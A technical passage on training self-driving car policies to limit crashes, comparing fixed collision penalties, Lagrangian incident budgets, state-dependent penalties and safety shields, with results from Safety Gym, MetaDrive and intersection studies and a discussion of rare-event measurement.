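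The same policy did worse among other kinds of traffic. In a simulator based on Waymo's recordings of real roads, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, or about 98 hours of driving. The researchers judged that the policy was at fault in five and could have avoided them. In most of the others, the scene began with a collision or another simulated car made one unavoidable. Five at-fault collisions in 98 hours is about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident of any kind in about 153,000 hours when the policy drove among copies of itself. The recorded scenes may be busier than ordinary driving, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

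*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) later found the same weakness when it compared a simple reward, covering only goals, collisions and leaving the road, with one that added terms such as comfort and lane alignment. With either reward, the cars were seldom at fault in collisions with copies of themselves, but they failed to adapt to traffic that followed a standard rule-based driver model. The collision rate depended on the other drivers as well as on the reward, so a penalty tuned in self-play could produce a very different rate on the road.

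*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used ideas from Gigaflow to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with the aim of eventually driving there. The policies performed worse than Apple's policy. They ignored stop signs, relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, and gained reward at traffic-light stop lines in ways the designers did not intend. However, they drove through the intersections in the researchers' constructed scenarios without collisions.

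More varied training can greatly lower the crash rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained without human data caused a collision in 42.8% of tests against rule-based traffic after training on 10 maps, and in 3.8% after training on 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards cars for behaving like a model trained on human driving, because a car that only maximises its reward may be unpredictable to people.

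Self-play may also make crashes milder. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared two versions of a driving model, one trained by self-play and one by imitating recorded driving. The self-play version collided at an average of 1.95 m/s and the imitation version at 5.27 m/s, which gives the same car about seven times as much energy. But the self-play version was more cautious and often got stuck while giving way, and the imitation version did better on the hardest tests, so a benchmark that rewards progress can rank the more dangerous version higher.

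None of these results shows how large a penalty must be to achieve a given crash rate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* observes that Gigaflow's method moves the designer's work from shaping the reward to choosing the range of each penalty and reward. A designer aiming for a particular crash rate would still have to try a range, train the policy and count the crashes.

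## Training to a limit on incidents instead of a fixed penalty

In constrained training, the designer sets the highest acceptable incident rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty as the car learns, looking for one that produces that rate. This way, the designer doesn't have to retrain the car whenever the crash rate comes out wrong.

### Letting the incident rate set the penalty

A Markov decision process models a task as states, actions and rewards, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For a car, the state might be the positions and speeds of everything nearby. A constrained Markov decision process can also have several costs, each with its own limit. For example, a designer who limits total collisions could add a stricter limit on collisions with pedestrians.

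The most common way to train a policy for such a problem is the Lagrangian method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025). It subtracts a penalty λ for each incident, as a fixed-penalty objective does, but changes λ during training:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy in simulation and measures its incident rate.
2. If the rate is above the budget β, the algorithm raises λ. If the rate is below β, it lowers λ, though never below zero.
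3. It adjusts the policy to collect more reward after the penalties, and returns to step 1.

The change in step 2 is

new λ = old λ + η × (measured rate − β)

where η controls how fast the penalty moves. With a budget of 3 incidents per 1,000 hours, a measured rate of 6 and an η of 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 rises to 0.8.

If training settles with the incident rate exactly at the budget, λ is the penalty at which the policy just meets the budget. Allowing one more incident per 1,000 hours would then gain roughly λ points of reward. If the policy stays below the budget anyway, λ falls to zero and incidents carry no penalty.

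### Three policies and a budget

Suppose a developer can choose among three policies. All figures are invented and are per 1,000 hours, and the score is the reward minus 0.5 for each incident.

| Policy | Reward | Incidents | Score | Score if incidents double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 3 | 12.5 | 11 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

A penalty of 0.5 selects B. If every incident rate doubles, perhaps because the developer adds more pedestrians to the simulator, the same penalty still selects B, and incidents rise from 3 to 6.

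With a budget of 3, the result changes. After the doubling, B is over the budget with 6 incidents and A is under it with 2. The best the developer can do is to use A for three-quarters of the driving and B for the rest:

incidents: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3

reward: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 14 = 11

The Lagrangian method arrives at these proportions without anyone calculating them. At a penalty of λ = 1, A and B both score 8. When λ is slightly below 1, B scores higher and exceeds the budget by 3, so λ rises by 3η. When λ is slightly above 1, A scores higher and is under the budget by 1, so λ falls by η. Training therefore runs about three rounds with A for every round with B.

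But if the developer keeps only the policy from the last round of training, that policy may be B. The car would then have twice the permitted number of incidents, even though the average over the final rounds met the limit. To get the mix, the developer would have to keep both policies and choose between them at random, for example at the start of each trip. A pedestrian who met a car running B would face three times the risk of one who met a car running A. A regulator who checked only the average would accept this, but a court might ask why the developer used B when it had a safer policy.

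A mix can also be best at the original incident rates. With a budget of 2, the best mix is half A and half B, which earns a reward of 12. B scores highest under any penalty between 0.4 and 2, and A scores highest under any penalty above 2. At a penalty of exactly 2, A, B and every mix of the two score 8, so no fixed penalty makes the equal mix score higher than every alternative.

A real car has more policies to choose from, since it can drive at many different speeds. Suppose there is also a policy D with 2 incidents. If its reward is 12.5, D scores highest at a penalty of 2. If its reward is 11.5, A or B scores higher than D at every penalty, even though D is the best single policy that meets the budget. The Lagrangian method would also miss D, because it always uses some penalty.

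The budget also responds only to changes that occur during training. If incidents double after the developer installs B, B will have 6 incidents whichever method produced it. Someone has to notice the increase and retrain the policy.

### Prices versus quantities

Economists face the same choice when they regulate pollution, since a government can tax each tonne or cap the number of tonnes. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that the two are equivalent if the government knows all the costs and benefits, under the usual assumptions about their shape. If it is unsure what clean air costs to produce, a tax may lead to the wrong amount of pollution, while a cap may force companies to spend too much or too little on preventing it. To a good approximation, the advantage of a price over a quantity is

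Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the error in the estimated marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of clean air. C″ is how quickly that marginal cost rises as the air gets cleaner. B″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative if each further improvement is worth less than the last. Setting a price is better when every unit of clean air is worth about the same, while setting a quantity is better when the benefit changes sharply at some point, such as the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming.

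This is partly an argument for penalties in driving. If each incident does the same harm however many others there are, B″ is zero and the formula favours a fixed penalty. Suppose each incident really does 0.5 points of harm. After the doubling, B is worth 14 − 0.5 × 6, or 11 points, while the mix that meets the budget is worth 11 − 0.5 × 3, or 9.5. The budget prevents three incidents, which would have done 1.5 points of harm in total, but it reduces reward by 3 points.

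The argument works only if the developer knows that 0.5 is the right figure. The designers who replied to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards until the car drove acceptably, so their penalties were not estimates of harm. A budget is also easier to defend if exceeding it has its own consequences, such as the loss of a permit, because the harm then jumps at a threshold.

Weitzman warns that finding the right quantity takes the same information as finding the right price. But for driving, the human crash rate provides a vague starting point. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A developer who wanted to match human drivers could pick a budget 32 times looser by using the second figure instead of the first.

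Weitzman also considered cost curves made of a few straight segments, like those of A, B and C. At a corner, a price and a quantity work equally well, just as any penalty from 0.4 to 2 results in 3 incidents for B. Along a straight segment, a price works very badly, because a tiny change in it moves the result from one end of the segment to the other.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early set of simulated tasks for comparing methods of constrained training. Its simple robots had to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. In most tasks, a robot received a cost of 1 for each time step in which it did something unsafe.

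Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used these tasks to argue for limits rather than fixed penalties. A designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety. Even a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure that the robot meets the requirement while it learns. They also expected a limit such as "do not strike a human" to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward.

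The robots trained on 18 tasks with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time acting unsafely and still comply. The baselines were PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms, trained with a reward that ignored safety. The table gives each result as a fraction of PPO's.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the budget | Cost rate over all of training |
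|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions removed nearly all the excess cost but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, kept more of the reward but stayed well over the budget. The four-legged robot could walk when training ignored safety, but with the Lagrangian method it earned at most 5% of PPO's reward.

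The experiment is good evidence that an adjustable penalty can enforce a budget. It does not show that a budget works better than a well-chosen fixed penalty, because none of the methods used such a penalty. Ray and colleagues also say that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which a lower value of the cost function no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is hard to accept for deaths on the road, though it may be true of a robot's distance from a vase.

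### Budgets in a driving simulator

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with the same Lagrangian version of PPO and again set a budget of 25 per trip. They used three settings of the simulator MetaDrive, each with denser traffic and larger maps than the last. They also tested a version with extra feedback from CLIP, an existing model that scores how well an image matches a written description, such as "a car about to crash".

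| Setting | Trips over 25, ordinary method | Trips over 100, ordinary method | Trips over 100, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 39.2% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The ordinary method exceeded its budget on both Hard and Medium, although the tests used the same pool of scenarios as the training. The budget of 25 applies to the average, so some trips above it are expected. But on Hard, 31.6% of trips had a cost above 100, so the average must have been above 31.6 even if all the other trips had a cost of zero. By the same reasoning, the average on Medium was above 26. One possible reason the method exceeded its budget is that the cars chose their actions partly at random in training but always took the preferred action in the tests.

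CLIP's feedback reduced the number of very costly trips on Hard but more than doubled it on Easy, and Tetteh and Fleming could not identify the cause of either change. Part of the improvement on Hard may have come from cars driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of trips had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

Driving less had a clearer effect in a simulated race. In 1,000 test runs, no car completed any of the course's seven stages, and the methods with lower costs were mostly those whose cars drove less far. A car can meet a budget by staying still, just as it can avoid a large penalty. A budget per kilometre would remove this loophole, but a car that crashed after a few metres would then have a very high incident rate, which could make training unstable.

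### What the limit applies to

The budgets in these experiments limit an average. A designer can instead limit the worst cases, every step, or the probability of any incident. Suppose two cars each make 100 trips and average one unsafe second per trip. Car X has one unsafe second on every trip, while Car Y has all 100 on a single trip.

| Limit | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at most 1 unsafe second per trip | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
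| An unsafe second on at most 5% of trips | Fails (100%) | Passes (1%) |
| An average of at most 10 over the worst 1% of trips | Passes (1) | Fails (100) |
| No unsafe second at any time | Fails | Fails |

The limit on the average has the same form as the EU's indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour. It would treat the two cars alike even if X's unsafe seconds were harmless moments of following too closely and Y's were a long drive on the wrong side of the road, unless the designer weighted the second kind more heavily.

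Researchers call a limit on the probability of an incident a chance constraint. The Swedish risk norm resembles one when converted to individual encounters, where it allows a 1% chance of a mild impact for each pedestrian on an urban road.

The average over the worst 1% of trips is an example of conditional value at risk. The closest legal equivalent is probably the FAA's rule on hidden faults, which an aeroplane can fail to meet because some flights would be too dangerous, even if the average risk is within the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have combined the Lagrangian method with chance constraints and with conditional value at risk. Estimating the average over the worst 1% takes much more driving than estimating the average over all trips, because 99 of every 100 trips provide almost no information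 about the worst 1%.

When a limit applies to every step, a single breach is a violation, as with the rule about stopped school buses. *Brain-SAD* (2026) calls these hard constraints, as opposed to soft limits on a cumulative cost, and notes that a driving system can combine the two. For example, a developer could forbid entering an occupied crossing and set a budget for injuries from all other causes.

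An intermediate form limits the expected future cost from every state in which the car can still meet the limit. This limit applies in fog even if fog is rare, whereas a car that drives badly in rare fog could still meet a limit on its average cost. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes enforcing the limit by replacing the single penalty with one that depends on the state. The penalty can then be high in fog without making the car slow on a clear road.

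*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods, each trained five times, in MetaDrive with twice the usual traffic density. It counted every time step in which the car collided or left the road as one violation, so one crash could count several times.

| Method | How it limits cost | Trips completed | Unsafe steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | One adjustable penalty | 74% | 9.2 |
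| Feasible Actor-Critic | An adjustable penalty that depends on the state | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | A fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit | 73% | 4.3 |
| Safety Layer | Replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | Hands over to a second, cautious policy when risk is high | 78% | 14.2 |

The state-dependent penalty gave the fewest unsafe steps but led to slightly fewer completed trips. None of the methods came close to the goal of zero unsafe steps. The ordinary Lagrangian method was also erratic, with 9.2 unsafe steps, plus or minus almost 5. Its penalty kept swinging up and down, and its results depended heavily on how fast the algorithm changed the penalty.

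Exact Penalty Optimization, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, applies a fixed penalty only to the part of the expected cost above the limit. In the example with a budget of 2, if the developer subtracts 5 points for each expected incident beyond the second, A scores 10, B scores 14 − 5 = 9, and the equal mix scores 12 because it has no excess. The disappointing version of D, with a reward of 11.5, would also beat A and B. A fixed penalty can therefore enforce a budget if it applies to the excess and is large enough. In this example, the penalty must be more than 2 points per incident for the equal mix to score highest.

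A developer doesn't know in advance how large the penalty must be. Zhang and colleagues found that too small a penalty could leave the cost above the limit, but that all sufficiently large penalties gave almost the same results. Choosing the penalty therefore takes much less precision than setting a fixed penalty for every incident.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before the car takes it and replaces it if it is too dangerous. Safety Layer and Recovery RL are both shields of a kind, but their poor results have different causes. Recovery RL relies on a learned estimate of future risk, which may be wrong. Safety Layer uses a simple linear formula to predict danger only one step ahead.

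A shield that checks only one step ahead acts too late at high speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. If that step is a tenth of a second, the shield doesn't predict a collision with a stationary obstacle until the car is about 2 metres away. Mobileye's following distance avoids this problem because its formula includes the whole braking distance.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues built a shield that accounts for the risk of collision until the end of the manoeuvre. Their simulated car had to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, where another car and a pedestrian might cross its path. They divided positions and speeds into a grid and, for each state and action, calculated the highest possible probability of completing the turn without a collision.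 The car could choose only actions for which this probability was above 99.99%. If there were none, it took the safest action.

They ran 10,000 simulations of each method. With both another car and a pedestrian, the results were:

| Method | Collisions | Average time steps to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| Training with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0.00% | 87 |
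| Trained choice among permitted actions | 0.00% | 28 |

The shield prevented every collision even when the car chose at random among the permitted actions, and training then made the car about three times faster. When only a pedestrian was present, the trained car with the shield was also faster than the one with the penalty, taking 17 steps instead of 23.

For comparison, Bouton and colleagues tried collision penalties between 1 and 5, with a reward of 1 for completing the turn. Among the penalties that left the car at least as fast as one choosing randomly from the permitted actions, 1.5 gave the fewest collisions. With a penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position.

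Zero collisions in 10,000 simulations gives 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below 0.03%, three times the 0.01% the shield was supposed to allow. Support for the 0.01% limit comes from the calculation, which depends on a model of how people move. In the model, a pedestrian's speed varies at random between 0 and 2 m/s, and the car knows which route everyone intends to take. Bouton and colleagues say the model has to be conservative for the result to hold on a real road.

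The calculation also wrongly assumes that the car will drive as safely as possible after the action it is considering, when the trained car in fact keeps choosing the fastest permitted actions. If each of 20 successive decisions carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of collision, each is within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. To limit the risk of the whole turn, the shield would have to track how much of the allowance the car has already used.

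A shield can also protect people during training, which neither a penalty nor a budget does. The car with the shield had no collisions while it learned, so it never received a collision penalty that could teach it to avoid collisions by itself. If the shield fails on the road, perhaps because the sensors miss a pedestrian, the car's policy may be more dangerous than one trained without a shield.

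If the policy proposes to accelerate and the shield makes the car brake, the developer should make sure the training data credits the good result to braking. Recovery RL stores both actions, because otherwise the main policy would keep proposing the same unsafe ones.

### Incidents too rare to train on

The budgets in these studies allow far more incidents than the EU's indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour. Apple's policy trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, which is about 80 million hours at the average speed in its long test. A policy that just met the EU figure would cause about eight deaths in that time.

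Suppose the algorithm adjusts the penalty 1,000 times, once every 80,000 hours. In about 992 rounds it measures a rate of zero and lowers λ slightly. In the other eight it measures 1 death in 80,000 hours, which is 125 times the budget, and raises λ sharply, even though the policy may have been no worse in those rounds. The algorithm would also have only eight deaths to learn from. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods need unsafe events to keep happening to learn about them. OpenAI said it was aiming for a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

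Setting the limit per encounter, as the Swedish researchers do, helps with mild impacts. It helps much less with the worst ones, because at a rate of 1 in a million encounters, most training rounds would again contain none.

Developers therefore often limit something more frequent that they expect to accompany crashes. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) limits how fast a racing car rotates and how far it slides sideways, with a separate adjustable penalty for each. The algorithm can measure both at every moment, long before the car spins off the track.

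For an ordinary car, the substitute might be a near miss. Suppose a developer finds that high-speed near misses lead to one death per 100,000, that low-speed ones lead to none, and that 10% of near misses occur at high speed. There is then one death per million near misses, so a budget of 10^-7 deaths per hour becomes 0.1 near misses per hour, a rate an algorithm can measure in an afternoon.

Training can change the relationship between near misses and deaths. Avoiding near misses in car parks reduces the reward only slightly, whereas slowing down on main roads reduces it a lot. The policy might therefore have fewer near misses in car parks and more on main roads. If half of its 0.1 near misses per hour were at high speed, it would meet the limit but cause 5 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, five times the original budget. Separate limits for high and low speeds would prevent this shift, but the developer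 would still have to recheck the relationship using the trained policy.

A plausible substitute may also fail to predict crashes. Tetteh and Fleming hoped that CLIP's scores would rise as a car approached a barrier. They compared moments up to 40 steps before a collision with other moments, using a measure on which 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction. All 96 results were between 0.15 and 0.50, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. The algorithm also averaged the scores over 20,000 steps before adjusting the penalty, which would have erased any warning they contained.

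A car that meets the right limit in simulation may still exceed it on the road. Apple's policy had far more incidents in recorded traffic than when driving among copies of itself, and no training method can correct for pedestrians that the simulator leaves out. To claim a rate of 10^-7 per hour on the road, the developer still needs about 30 million hours of driving without a death, or equally strong evidence of another kind.

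That evidence has to be about the policy in the car, because training twice with the same settings can give different results. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated their training with CLIP, the share of trips with a cost above 100 differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the two sets of cars. If a developer retrains a policy after approval, even with the same budget and simulator, nobody has measured the new policy's crash rate.
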